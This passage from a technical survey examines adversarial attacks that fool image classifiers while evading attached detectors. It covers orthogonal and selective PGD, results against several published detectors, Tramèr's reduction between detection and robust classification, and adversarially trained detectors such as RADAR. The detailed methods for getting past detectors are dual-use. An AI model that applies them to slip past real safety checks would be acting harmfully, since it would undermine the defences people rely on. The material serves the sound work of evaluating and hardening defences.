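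Orthogonal PGD fails on the same example if it starts from the clean input. Its classifier steps leave v·δ at exactly 0, and a perturbation of length 1 with v·δ = 0 can move at most 0.5 along w, which is not enough to fool the classifier. The attack gets stuck there with its allowance of 0.2 on the detection score unused, which is another case of perturbation waste. Starting from an image that already fools the classifier would avoid this, because the attack would then begin with detector steps.

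Carlini wrote that plain and orthogonal steps give the same result if the attack runs for long enough. The example shows that they can give different results when the budget is small.

Bryniarski and colleagues tested their attacks on four defences:

- a version of the honeypot defence that ignores a random set of neurons when it computes the similarity
- Dense Layer Analysis (DLA), which trains a second network to recognise attacks from the classifier's hidden-layer activations
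- the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID), which compares the classifier's predictions with those of a second classifier that applies a wavelet transform to the image first
- a detector based on steganalysis, the search for hidden messages in images, which looks at the differences between neighbouring pixels

The table gives the share of attacks that reached a randomly chosen target label without the detector flagging them. The budgets are L∞ distances, and 0.031 is about 8/255. The first three defences ran on CIFAR-10 and the steganalysis detector on ImageNet.

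| Defence | Attack | Budget 0.01, 5% false positives | Budget 0.01, 50% | Budget 0.031, 5% | Budget 0.031, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Selective | 99.8% | 50.5% | 99.6% | 62.8% |
| Honeypot | Orthogonal | 100% | 93% | 100% | 92% |
| DLA | Selective | 83% | 44.1% | 100% | 86.5% |
| DLA | Orthogonal | 37.4% | 16.3% | 100% | 71.8% |
| SID | Selective | 91.1% | 49.1% | 100% | 88.6% |
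| SID | Orthogonal | 93.1% | 76.6% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Steganalysis | Orthogonal | 98.8% | 54% | 100% | 62% |

Bryniarski and colleagues report that attacks in the original evaluations succeeded 2% of the time against the honeypot, at most 13% against DLA, at most 9% against SID and 3% against steganalysis. Their new attacks succeeded at least 99.6% of the time at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255 and a 5% false positive rate. Images that satisfied both goals therefore existed for all four defences, but the original attacks rarely found them.

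It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the new update rules. Bryniarski and colleagues compare their attacks with those in the original papers, which may have been weak for other reasons, and give no results for a well-tuned weighted sum. Carlini's honeypot experiment is better evidence on that point, though it covers only one defence. The steganalysis result is also less direct than the others. The original detector gave no useful gradients, so Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt it with a small neural network in place of its classifier and a smooth approximation of its pixel statistics.

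Neither orthogonal nor selective steps were always better. Against DLA at the smaller budget, orthogonal steps succeeded 37.4% of the time and selective steps 83%. If Bryniarski and colleagues had run only orthogonal PGD, they might have concluded that most images had no solution within that budget. Selective steps did worse against the honeypot at a 50% false positive rate, so it makes sense to try both.

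Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their attack blindly to other defences, because other ways of avoiding perturbation waste may suit a given defence better.

### Opposing gradients in a newer detector

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, measured the conflict between the two goals directly. Their detector relies on the observation that an attack's effect on a network often grows sharply at a few layers instead of building up evenly. It combines two scores:

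- Recovery testing (RT) uses small networks to reconstruct the classifier's earlier layers from its last hidden layer. The score is high if the reconstruction errors are large and concentrated in a few layers.
- Logit-layer testing (LT) applies slight, learned transformations to the image. The score is high if the prediction changes a lot compared with the hidden layers.

The combined score, RLT, puts both on a common scale and adds their squares.

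Yun and colleagues took 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 images from successful PGD attacks on the classifier alone. For each image, they computed the gradients that an attacker would follow to fool the classifier and to lower each detection score. They measured the cosine between these gradients, which is −1 if the goals are directly opposed and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Images | Classifier and RT: median cosine | Negative | Classifier and LT: median cosine | Negative |
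|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −0.031 | 54.2% | −0.070 | 61.3% |
| Successful PGD | −0.762 | 99.8% | 0.088 | 40.7% |

On successful attacks, fooling the classifier further almost always raised the RT score. This is good evidence that the two goals conflict, and it explains why each step of an attack can undo the last one. But the conflict is local. It was hardly present at the clean images, where an attack starts, and Yun and colleagues measured it at images that an attacker trying to evade the detector might never have reached.

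A solution can also exist when the gradients oppose each other. In the two-dimensional example, there is no solution only when the cosine is below about −0.90, which corresponds to an angle of 25.3 degrees between w and v. A cosine of −0.762 corresponds to an angle of about 40 degrees, so a solution exists. The exact cut-off depends on the thresholds and the budget, so the cosine alone is not enough to determine whether a real detector is safe.

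The joint success rates are more informative. Yun and colleagues attacked the classifier and RLT together with a budget of 8/255, using both orthogonal PGD and a weighted sum at three values of λ. They do not report selective steps. They give the share of images on which the attack failed, so the table shows 100% minus that share.

| Attack | 5% false positives | 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|
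| Orthogonal PGD | 66.3% | 19.2% |
| Weighted sum, λ = 0.25 | 76.6% | 25.2% |
| Weighted sum, λ = 0.5 | 77.4% | 27.0% |
| Weighted sum, λ = 1 | 79.3% | 31.5% |

So at a 5% false positive rate, most images had a solution within the budget despite the opposing gradients. This time the weighted sum did better than orthogonal PGD at every λ. It did best at the largest of the three λ values tested, so a larger one might have done better still, but at 5% false positives the differences between the three were smaller than the variation between runs. Yun and colleagues name stronger attacks on the detector as future work.

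The choice of attack even changed which detector looked best. Yun and colleagues also tested RT and LT separately, each against an attack aimed at that score. These are the joint success rates at 50% false positives:

| Detection score | Orthogonal PGD | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| LT alone | 44.7% | 53.5% |
| RT alone | 43.8% | 24.4% |
| Both (RLT) | 19.2% | 31.5% |

RT alone was harder to beat than the combination with the weighted sum, but much easier with orthogonal PGD. Under the stronger attack in each row, the combination does best, at 31.5% compared with 43.8% for RT and 53.5% for LT.

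The same problem affects comparisons between papers. Yun and colleagues list older defences next to their own in a table, using results for orthogonal PGD. The table shows DLA resisting 62.6% of attacks at a budget of 0.01, but selective PGD had already cut this to 17% in 2021.

It is more plausible that no solution exists when the classifier itself is hard to fool. When Yun and colleagues added their detector to a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples, the weighted-sum attack succeeded on only about 6.5% of images at 5% false positives. Changing λ from 0.25 to 1 made almost no difference. In the two-dimensional example, such training would be like raising the threshold that w·δ has to reach. At 30 degrees, raising it from 0.6 to 0.67 is enough to remove every solution. But Yun and colleagues report no orthogonal or selective attack on this version, so a better attack might still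 find solutions.

### Two models that have to agree

In some systems, the attacker has to fool two models and also make their mistakes match. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) presents a detector that requires this in automated driving. One model draws boxes around the objects in a road scene, and another traces their outlines. The detector compares the two results and computes a consistency score, which is 1 if both models find the same objects in the same places. It flags the image if the score is too low.

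The table shows how mean average precision (mAP) changed as the attacks became more ambitious. mAP measures how well each model finds objects, so the attacker wants it to be low. All attacks used PGD, and the standard budget was 16/255.

| Attack | mAP, boxes | mAP, outlines | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| On the box model only | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| On the outline model only | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
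| On both models | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| On both models, with a consistency term | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

Adding the consistency term made the models agree more but made the attack less damaging, which is the familiar trade-off. Both models still performed terribly. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), Leong also found that, with text, evading two safety classifiers together was harder than evading one.

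The driving experiment does not rule out more consistent attacks. Chen and colleagues optimised only a weighted sum of consistency (weight β) and damage to the two models (weight 1 − β), and did not try selective or orthogonal steps. Their consistency term also compared the models' raw proposals, before the step that removes duplicate boxes, whereas the detector's score compares the final objects. An attack can therefore do well on the consistency term without raising the detector's score much.

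The results at extreme weights point to the same problem. Even at β = 0.995, the detector had an AUC of 0.95. An attacker who cared only about consistency could leave the image unchanged, which would give an average score of 0.91 and an AUC of about 0.5. The attack was far from that point, so either β was still too low for the relative sizes of the losses or the consistency term was a poor substitute for the score. Chen and colleagues interpret the high AUC as a sign that their loss could be improved.

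## Whether detecting attacks is easier than resisting them

A failed attack does not prove that no image can get past both a classifier and its detector. Tramèr (2021) showed in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that if no change to an image up to a given size gets past both, the pair can be turned into an ordinary classifier, with no detector, that withstands every change up to half that size.

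Robust classifiers have proved very hard to build. If a good detector implies a robust classifier, then impressive results for detectors warrant as much suspicion as those for classifiers. Many researchers had assumed that detection was easier, since noticing that something is wrong with an image seems simpler than working out what it originally showed.

### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr treats the classifier and detector as one system that either returns a label or rejects the image. He measures two things:

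- The clean error is the share of unaltered images for which the system does not return the right label. Rejecting a clean image counts as an error, so a system can't do well by rejecting everything.
- The robust error with detection, at distance ε, is the share of images for which the system either fails on the clean image or accepts at least one altered version within ε under a wrong label.

For a classifier with no detector, the robust error is the share of images that have at least one mislabelled version within the budget. The theorem then says:

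For any distance metric, if a system has clean error α and robust error with detection β at distance ε, we can construct a classifier with clean error at most α and robust error at most β at distance ε/2.

The new classifier handles an image x̂, which may or may not be an attack, as follows:

1. Run the system on x̂. If it returns a label, return that label.
2. If the system rejects x̂, search the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and return the label of that image.
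3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

Suppose ε is 8/255 and the system is robust on x, a photograph of a frog. This means it labels x "frog" and never accepts an image within 8/255 of x under any other label. An attacker changes x by at most 4/255 to get x̂.

If the system accepts x̂, the label has to be "frog", because x̂ is less than 8/255 from x and the system accepts no wrong labels within 8/255 of x. If the system rejects x̂, the search for a nearby image that the system accepts will succeed, because x is within 4/255 of x̂ and the system accepts x. The search might find some other image first, but by the triangle inequality that image is at most 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 from x, so the answer is still "frog".

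The new classifier can therefore fail on a version of x only if the original system was not robust on x, so its robust error is at most β. On clean images it repeats every label the system returns, so its clean error is at most α.

The argument fails for changes larger than half the budget. If the attacker could change x by 5/255, the search would need a radius of 5/255 to be sure of reaching x. It might then find an image 10/255 from x, where the system may well accept a wrong label.

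Tramèr compares detecting and resisting attacks to detecting and correcting errors in a code. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because turning one valid message into the other takes three flips. But if the receiver corrects errors by picking the nearest valid message, it can correct only one flipped bit.

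The search makes the new classifier far too slow to use. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and each can take about nine values within 4/255 of its current one, which gives roughly 10²⁹³¹ images to check. A gradient-based search would be faster, but it could miss the accepted images, and the classifier would then output an arbitrary label.

### Checking a claim from 2026

Few papers report the robust error with detection. Tramèr gives an upper bound on it by adding the classifier's clean error, the detector's false positive rate and the share of attacks the detector misses. The true error can be lower because the sum may count some images twice.

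*Learning to Verify* reports all three numbers for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Its classifier mislabels 7.02% of clean images and its detector flags 5.55% of them. Among PGD attacks that target both models and fool the classifier, 57.23% get past the detector. The accuracy this implies at 4/255 is at least

100% − 7.02% − 5.55% − 57.23% = 30.2%

Tramèr reports that the best robust accuracy at 4/255 in 2021 was about 79% for classifiers trained without extra data. Unless a stronger attack has since lowered that record, it is at least as high in 2026. A claim that implies 30% robust accuracy is therefore no cause for suspicion.

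With the same clean error and false positive rate, the claimed detection performance would imply a classifier better than the 2021 record only if the detector missed fewer than about 8.4% of attacks. Many papers have reported miss rates that low.

### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr ran this check on 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier that would be more robust, at half the budget, than the best one he could find. None of the 12 papers claimed such an advance. The table shows the seven detectors described in earlier sections.

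| Detector | Dataset and budget | Implied accuracy at half the budget | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse | MNIST, L∞ 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Feinman | CIFAR-10, L2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Miller | CIFAR-10, L2 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Roth | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Li | CIFAR-10, L∞ 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, L∞ 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| Yu | ImageNet, L∞ 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

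Some of these gaps are very large, but others are small. Yu and colleagues claim a result only two percentage points better than the best classifier's.

The 75% for Miller and colleagues appears to be 100% minus their peak joint success rate of 25%. Subtracting their 14% false positive rate as well would leave 61%, and the classifier's errors on clean inputs would lower it a little further. The result would still be about twice the best classifier's 30%.

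The oddest claim concerns a detector by Jayaram Raghuram and colleagues, tested on MNIST with an L2 budget of 8.9. This budget is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker can often turn the image into a genuine example of another digit, which a detector should not flag. Yet the reported results imply 74% accuracy at half the budget, where the best classifier achieved 0%.

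Most of the 14 papers tested their detectors only against fixed attacks that were not designed to evade them. Tramèr took the reported detection rates as estimates of the worst case, so the audit mainly shows that the rates are poor worst-case estimates. They may well be correct for the attacks used.

A detector can pass the check and still not work. Roth and colleagues' noise test passed, although logit matching had already defeated it. The honeypot defence would pass too, although its robustness claim was wrong. Bryniarski and colleagues give its classifier's accuracy as 87% and the originally reported attack success rate as 2%, at a budget of 0.01 and 5% false positives. Those figures imply 80% accuracy at 0.005, or about 1.3/255, which was plausible because the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison already reached 85% at 2/255.

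### A bottleneck in data or in computation

Tramèr also proved the converse. A classifier with robust error β at ε/2 can be converted into a system that rejects an image if the classifier labels any other image within ε/2 of it differently. This system's clean error and its robust error with detection at ε are both at most β.

To see why this works, suppose an attacker moves x by up to ε and the classifier mislabels the result, x̂. The midpoint between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both. A classifier that is robust around x labels the midpoint correctly, so x̂ has a neighbour with a different label and the system rejects it. (Tramèr states this for any metric, but the proof needs a midpoint, which L2 and L∞ always provide and some other metrics do not.)

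So detection is easier in one respect, because the option to reject doubles the perturbation budget that a defence can cover. But turning a classifier into a detector lowers accuracy on clean images, because the resulting detector also rejects any clean image that is too close to a class boundary. A classifier with 79% robust accuracy at 4/255 is therefore guaranteed to yield only 79% accuracy on clean images. Turning a detector into a classifier doesn't cause this loss.

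Neither theorem rules out an efficient detector. Such a detector would imply only that there is a robust classifier that is too slow to run. Researchers generally assume that robust classification is possible, because people recognise slightly altered images without trouble.

The audit is persuasive only if extra computing time would not make robust classifiers much easier to build. Tramèr says nobody knows whether this is true, but gives two reasons to think it is. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for one artificial task, a more robust classifier needs more training data however much computing power is available. On CIFAR-10, classifiers trained on adversarial examples can reach 100% robust accuracy on their training images, so the difficulty is in generalizing to new images.

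In other tasks, computation can be the limit. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) constructs a two-class task for which a very robust classifier exists but, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn it. Tramèr's theorem does not show that detection is hard there, because a detector would imply only a slow robust classifier. Tramèr considers such tasks unnatural and argues from human vision that classifying photographs is not one of them.

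Limits caused by a shortage of data do carry over to detectors. The construction uses an already trained system and needs no new training images, so if robust classification at ε/2 requires a certain amount of data, robust detection at ε requires at least as much.

The theorem also covers only the worst case, in which every altered image within the budget counts, whether or not a real attacker would find it. A detector that stops 99% of attackers who don't know about it may be useful, but we can't infer anything about robust classifiers from its success. The theorem does not cover attacks that place a patch over part of an image, because the usual way of measuring a patch's size does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

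*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) proves a related equivalence between detection and "mitigation", where the defender may compute a new answer after seeing the input. For classification, a defence of one kind exists exactly when the other does. This equivalence involves no slow search and no limit on how much the attacker changes the input. But a mitigating defence may still flag inputs that it can't answer correctly, whereas Tramèr's classifier always has to give a label, so the result does not provide a fast version of his construction.

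A defense that mitigates attacks by computing a new answer can also detect them, by flagging an input if the new answer differs from the classifier's. This works because each input has only one right label. For tasks with many valid answers, there is a constructed example in which mitigation is possible and detection is not, assuming that certain cryptographic tools exist.

### Seeing the test images first

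Rejection can help more if the defender sees the test images before choosing a classifier, a setting called transduction. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) combines transduction with Tramèr's rule of rejecting images near a class boundary, using a radius of ε/3.

For two classes, their theorem bounds the error at ε if some classifier in the chosen family makes no errors at 2ε/3. An earlier theorem for transduction without rejection needs a classifier that makes no errors at 2ε. Their guarantee holds only if the method finds a suitable classifier, and it may not find one even when one exists.

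A practical version of the method reached 73.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier cited for comparison. This is a test result without a proof. The comparison favours the new method because rejecting an altered image counts as a success, and the ordinary classifier cannot reject images.

### When rejecting an image has a cost

Tramèr's definition carries no penalty for rejecting an altered image, however small the change. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that this ignores the consequences of rejection. If a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered speed limit sign, a person may have to take over, so forcing rejections can be a worthwhile attack in itself.

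In one MNIST example, a method called CCAT, which trains a classifier to be unsure about adversarial examples, rejected only 1.82% of clean digits and had 75.5% robust accuracy with detection at a perturbation budget of 0.4. But for 99.3% of digits, it rejected at least one version that differed from the original by no more than 0.02.

Chen and colleagues therefore count rejections as errors within a chosen share p of the budget. Setting p = 0 gives Tramèr's measure, and p = 1 treats every rejection as an error. For two-class tasks, they consider a system that rejects images within δε of a classifier's boundary. They prove that its error is no higher than the robust error of the classifier alone at distance

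ε′ = max( (p + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε )

The two terms are equal when δ = (1 − p)/2, which gives the smallest possible ε′, (1 + p)ε/2. For a budget of 8/255, the classifier then has to be robust at these distances:

| Rejections count as errors | Distance at which the classifier must be robust |
|---|---|
| Only for clean images (p = 0) | 4/255 |
| For changes up to 4/255 (p = 0.5) | 6/255 |
| For all changes (p = 1) | 8/255 |

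The first row is Tramèr's converse. The advantage of detection shrinks from a factor of two to nothing as more rejections count as errors. Chen and colleagues also show that the bound is tight, so no method can beat it on every task.

Their defence, CPR, is a practical version of this system. It runs a short PGD attack on each incoming image and rejects the image if the attack changes its label. PGD can miss a nearby image with a different label, so CPR offers no guarantee. Chen and colleagues therefore tested it with attacks designed to defeat it. The table shows error rates on CIFAR-10 when each system rejects about 5% of the clean images it would otherwise label correctly. TRADES is a method for training robust classifiers.

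| System | Budget | Error if rejecting altered images is free | Error if rejections count up to 10% of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES with CPR | 8/255 | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| TRADES, rejecting unsure predictions | 8/255 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| CCAT | 8/255 | 72.3% | 100% |
| TRADES with CPR | 16/255 | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| TRADES, rejecting unsure predictions | 16/255 | 84.9% | 84.9% |
| CCAT | 16/255 | 91.2% | 100% |

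CPR has the lowest error at both budgets, and counting rejections of slightly perturbed images does not change it. Its 42.9% error means 57.1% robust accuracy with detection, which easily passes Tramèr's check. CCAT fails completely once these rejections count. At 8/255, though, 10% of the budget is less than one brightness level, and an ordinary image file cannot store a change that small.

CPR does worse when there is also a penalty for rejecting images with larger changes. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, Chen and colleagues tried a rejection penalty that starts at 1 for clean images and falls gradually to 0 at the edge of the budget. Under one version of this penalty, TRADES with CPR had an average loss of 0.130, compared with 0.075 for TRADES with ordinary confidence-based rejection.

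Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) prove in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* that, in two-class problems, a classifier that can abstain becomes more robust only by performing worse on unaltered data, however the designer chooses which inputs to reject. The size of this loss depends on the method. In *Playing it Safe*, Laidlaw (2019) trained a classifier together with the region where it abstains, and it was more accurate and more robust than a robust classifier that simply abstained near its decision boundary.

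### Detectors with a proof

In *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021) looked for a certified defence because attacks had repeatedly broken earlier detectors. Such a defence comes with a proof, for each image it covers, that no change within the budget can succeed.

An earlier approach derives a detector from a certified classifier. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) describes how to compute a region that contains every hidden-layer output an attacker could produce within the budget. An image passes the check if the whole region leads to one label, since no allowed change can then alter that label. If an attacker turns a correctly labelled image x into a mislabelled x′, then x′ must fail the check, because x is within the budget of x′ and has a different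 label. A defender who flags every image that fails the check therefore catches every such attack, but also flags clean images near a decision boundary and others for which the computed region is too large.

Sheikholeslami and colleagues instead train one network with an extra "abstain" class, much like Grosse's adversarial class. For an image with true label y, the proof has to show that

max( z_y, z_a ) > z_k

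for every wrong class k and every altered image within the budget. Here z_y, z_a and z_k are the logits of the true class, the abstain class and the wrong class. The highest logit then always belongs to the true class or the abstain class, so the system never returns a wrong label.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022), which extends the method to several abstain classes, gives the original training loss as

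L_robust + λ₁ · L_abstain + λ₂ · L_natural

The first term penalises wrong labels under the worst allowed change and ignores the abstain class. The second uses the smaller of the classifier's loss and the detector's loss, so the network can reduce it by either labelling an altered image correctly or rejecting it. The third is the ordinary loss on clean images. Without the first and third terms, the network could reject everything. λ₂ sets the weight of clean accuracy relative to robustness.

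Tramèr compared the certified results for this method on CIFAR-10 with those of a certified classifier that has no reject option.

| Budget with detection | Certified accuracy with detection | Certified accuracy of the classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

The numbers are within two percentage points of each other, as we would expect from his theorems if current methods for the two tasks are equally good. However, there are only two comparisons. He also notes that the theorems matter less for certified defences, because extra computing time clearly helps to prove robustness. At the same budget of 8/255, the option to reject raises certified accuracy from 33% to 37%.

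Rejecting every image that the certified classifier can't verify at 4/255 would give nearly the same protection at 8/255 as the joint method, but the system would label only 39% of clean images correctly. The joint method can accept a clean image even without a proof covering every altered version of it, so its clean accuracy can be higher than its certified accuracy of 37%. The remaining 63% of images are not all open to attack, since a proof can also fail because its bounds are too loose.

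## Whether training the detector on joint attacks helps

Most attempts to harden a detector lack the proof that comes with a certified detector. The defender runs the joint attack during training, trains the detector on the resulting images, and repeats this as the detector improves. This method is called adversarial training, and Mądry and colleagues used it to make classifiers more robust. Applying it to the detector is attractive because the classifier, and its accuracy on clean images, can stay unchanged.

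However, the detector learns only from the attacks that the defender generates. If the training attack rarely finds images that both fool the classifier and evade the detector, the detector has few such images to train on, and a test with the same attack won't reveal the problem.

### The dynamic adversary

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, proposed an early version. They trained their hidden-layer detector against what they call a dynamic adversary, which maximises

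(1 − σ) · J_cls(x′, y) + σ · J_det(x′, 1)

J_cls is the classifier's loss for the true label y. J_det is the detector's loss for the label 1, which means "adversarial". At σ = 0 the attack uses only J_cls, and at σ = 1 it uses only J_det. In between, this is the usual weighted sum with λ = σ/(1 − σ).

The attack adds up the signs of the two gradients instead of the gradients themselves:

step = α · [ (1 − σ) · sign(∇J_cls) + σ · sign(∇J_det) ]

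If both gradients point towards a brighter pixel, the pixel brightens by the full α. If they point in opposite directions, it moves by (1 − 2σ)α in the classifier's direction, which is 0.4α at σ = 0.3 and 0 at σ = 0.5. The balance therefore does not depend on the size of the two losses.

During training, Metzen and colleagues froze the classifier and generated new attacks for every batch. They attacked each image with 50% probability, using the current detector's gradients and a random σ between 0 and 1. They warned that such training could oscillate, because the detector and the attack keep adapting to each other and the detector may lose what it learned earlier, but they found that it converged without careful tuning.

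They tested the detector on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 1/255 and eleven values of σ. They measured its accuracy on a mixture of clean images and successful attacks, where guessing gives 50%. When the detector was trained only on attacks that targeted the classifier alone, its accuracy fell to almost 50% at σ = 0.3 and 0.4, while the classifier's accuracy dropped below 30%. When it was trained on the dynamic adversary, its accuracy stayed above 70% at every σ.

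That is a clear improvement but still weak protection. Metzen and colleagues give no false positive rate for this test, but if clean and attacked images count equally, 70% accuracy means the detection rate is 40 percentage points above the false positive rate. At a 5% false positive rate, for example, the detector would catch 45% of successful attacks.

There are two proposed explanations for the improvement from training the detector on joint attacks. Training may reduce the number of images that fool the classifier and evade the detector, or it may scatter them so irregularly that gradient descent has trouble finding them. Only a reduction in their number would help against an attacker with a better search method.

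### One detector for each class

In *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019) count Metzen's detector among those that Carlini and Wagner's attacks had weakened. They train a separate detector for each class. If the classifier returns "airplane", only the airplane detector checks the image.

A joint attack on this system has to find an image that the classifier calls an airplane and the airplane detector accepts. The training attack drops the condition about the classifier. It takes images from other classes and changes them to raise the airplane detector's score as far as possible. For class k, with detector h_k, training minimises the sum of two averages:

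- max L( h_k(x + δ), 0 ) over all changes with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, averaged over images x from other classes
- L( h_k(x), 1 ), averaged over clean images x of class k

The label 1 means a genuine image of class k. The training is "asymmetrical" because it attacks only the images from other classes.

Dropping the condition that attacks must also fool the classifier removes the need to balance two goals and makes the training stricter. Every image that fools both models fools the detector, so a detector that resisted all attacks on itself would also resist all joint attacks. Yin and colleagues describe this as a performance guarantee, but they don't prove it, because PGD only estimates the maximum loss. The result also depends on PGD's settings, since the detectors did not become robust with the step size that Mądry and colleagues had used to train their CIFAR-10 classifier.

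Yin and colleagues built two systems from the detectors. The integrated system labels an image with an ordinary classifier, then runs the detector for the predicted class. The generative system uses only the detectors. It picks the class whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the image if that score is low.

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the individual detectors performed well under attack. The first had an AUC of 0.923 against the 40-step attack used in training and 0.920 against a 500-step attack.

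Attacking the integrated system was harder. Yin and colleagues first tried Carlini and Wagner's method of adding an "adversarial" class, but the search got stuck. The highest logit among the wrong classes kept switching between positive and negative while the detector still firmly flagged the image. The cause is probably the flaw noted earlier, that the method works only if the classifier's highest logit is positive.

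They switched to a two-stage attack similar to selective PGD. Once the classifier is wrong, the second stage raises the highest score among the wrong classes' detectors.

Researchers re-tested thirteen defences in 2020, including this one, which they initially expected to survive. Then they noticed that the second stage can raise the wrong detector's score. Suppose the attack has changed a photograph of a frog so that the classifier calls it a truck. The airplane detector gives the image a score of 1, the truck detector gives it −3, and the system rejects images that score below 0. The attack keeps raising the airplane score because it is the highest, but the system uses the truck detector's score and rejects the image.

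Their own attack picks a target class, pushes the classifier to that class by a small margin, and then raises the score of that class's detector. They ran it for 100 steps on each of the nine wrong classes and kept the best result. They also attacked the generative system one class at a time. The table shows robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 and a 5% false positive rate.

| System | Original attack | One target class at a time |
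|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 30% | 11% |
| Generative | 55% | 37% |

The new attacks therefore succeeded on up to 89% and 63% of images. Doubling the number of steps and restarting ten times lowered the accuracy by only one more percentage point, so these estimates are probably close to the truth. Unlike most detectors in the earlier sections, this one kept some robustness.

But it did not beat an adversarially trained classifier with no detector. In tests by Yin and colleagues, the classifier by Mądry and colleagues had 46.9% robust accuracy at the same budget. The generative system had seemed better, at 55%, until a stronger attack lowered its accuracy.

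The same caution applies to its results at larger budgets, because these tests used the original attack, which raises the highest wrong detector score even if the true class's score rises along with it. On MNIST, raising the budget from the 0.3 used in training to 0.4 increased the error of Mądry's classifier from 8% to 94.1%, while the generative system remained somewhat robust. On CIFAR-10, raising the budget from 8/255 to 12/255 caused no such jump in error for either system, and their errors were similar.

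### RADAR's near-perfect results

Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, report much stronger protection. Their method, RADAR, never changes the classifier f and trains only the detector g. It starts from this objective:

min over g of the average of max [ L_CE( f(x + δ), y ) + L_BCE( g(x + δ), adv ) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

L_CE is the classifier's cross-entropy loss for the true label, and L_BCE is the detector's loss for the label "adversarial". The attacker chooses the perturbation δ to raise both losses, and the defender then adjusts the detector to lower L_BCE. Because the gradients of the two losses may conflict, Lapid and colleagues use the selective and orthogonal attacks from Bryniarski and colleagues instead of maximizing the sum of the losses.

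They first trained each detector on ordinary PGD attacks. They then trained it for another 20 passes through the data, on equal numbers of clean images and new orthogonal PGD attacks against the current detector. The L∞ budget was 16/255 and the attacks ran for 100 steps. They used six network designs on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 50 classes from ImageNet. The table gives average joint success rates at a 5% false positive rate.

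| Dataset | Orthogonal PGD, before | Orthogonal PGD, after | Selective PGD, before | Selective PGD, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 1% | 85% | 2% |
| SVHN | 98% | 0% | 98% | 0% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 98% | 0% | 99% | 0% |

The worst result after training was 6%, for one network on CIFAR-10. The detectors also worked with classifiers they had not been trained with, mostly with an AUC of 0.99 or more. They had not been trained on selective PGD either, but it uses the same two gradients and the same budget as orthogonal PGD, so the two attacks are not very different.

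Tramèr's check gives a reason to doubt the reported robustness. The VGG-13 classifier mislabels 5.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images, its detector rejects 5%, and the joint success rate at 16/255 rounds to zero. By Tramèr's check, these figures imply a classifier with about 89% robust accuracy at 8/255, whereas the best ordinary classifier that Palumbo and colleagues cited reached 66.6%.

The attacks also became less successful as the budget grew. In a comparison with other defences, selective PGD succeeded against RADAR on 0.8% of images at a budget of 0.01 and 0.2% at the larger budget of 8/255. When Lapid and colleagues varied the budget more widely, success rates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet reached as high as 17% but generally fell at larger budgets. As in the tests by Miller and colleagues, the low rates at large budgets must understate the risk.

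The detectors may have learned to recognise large changes in particular. Metzen and colleagues had seen something similar with attacks that ignored the detector. Detectors trained on large changes often missed small ones, although those trained on small changes usually caught larger ones.

The attack's settings may have contributed. Its step size was 0.03, or 7.65/255, which is almost half the training budget and nearly all of an 8/255 budget. If Lapid and colleagues kept that step size when they tested a budget of 0.01, every step would have pushed each pixel to the edge of the budget, so the attack could not have made fine adjustments. Their printed formula for orthogonal PGD also repeats the mistake in the original paper, so code that followed it literally would take ordinary steps, sometimes backwards.

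Lapid and colleagues also plot the attacker's loss. Before RADAR training, the loss quickly drops to zero. Afterwards, it levels off orders of magnitude higher, which they interpret as robustness. Gradient masking could produce the same plot, and their tests cannot rule that out because all of the tests used gradients.

Training clearly made these particular attacks much harder, since they beat the untrained detectors almost every time. But the results come from RADAR's own developers, and they do not show how RADAR would do against an attack designed for the trained detector.

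### A second network that recovers the label

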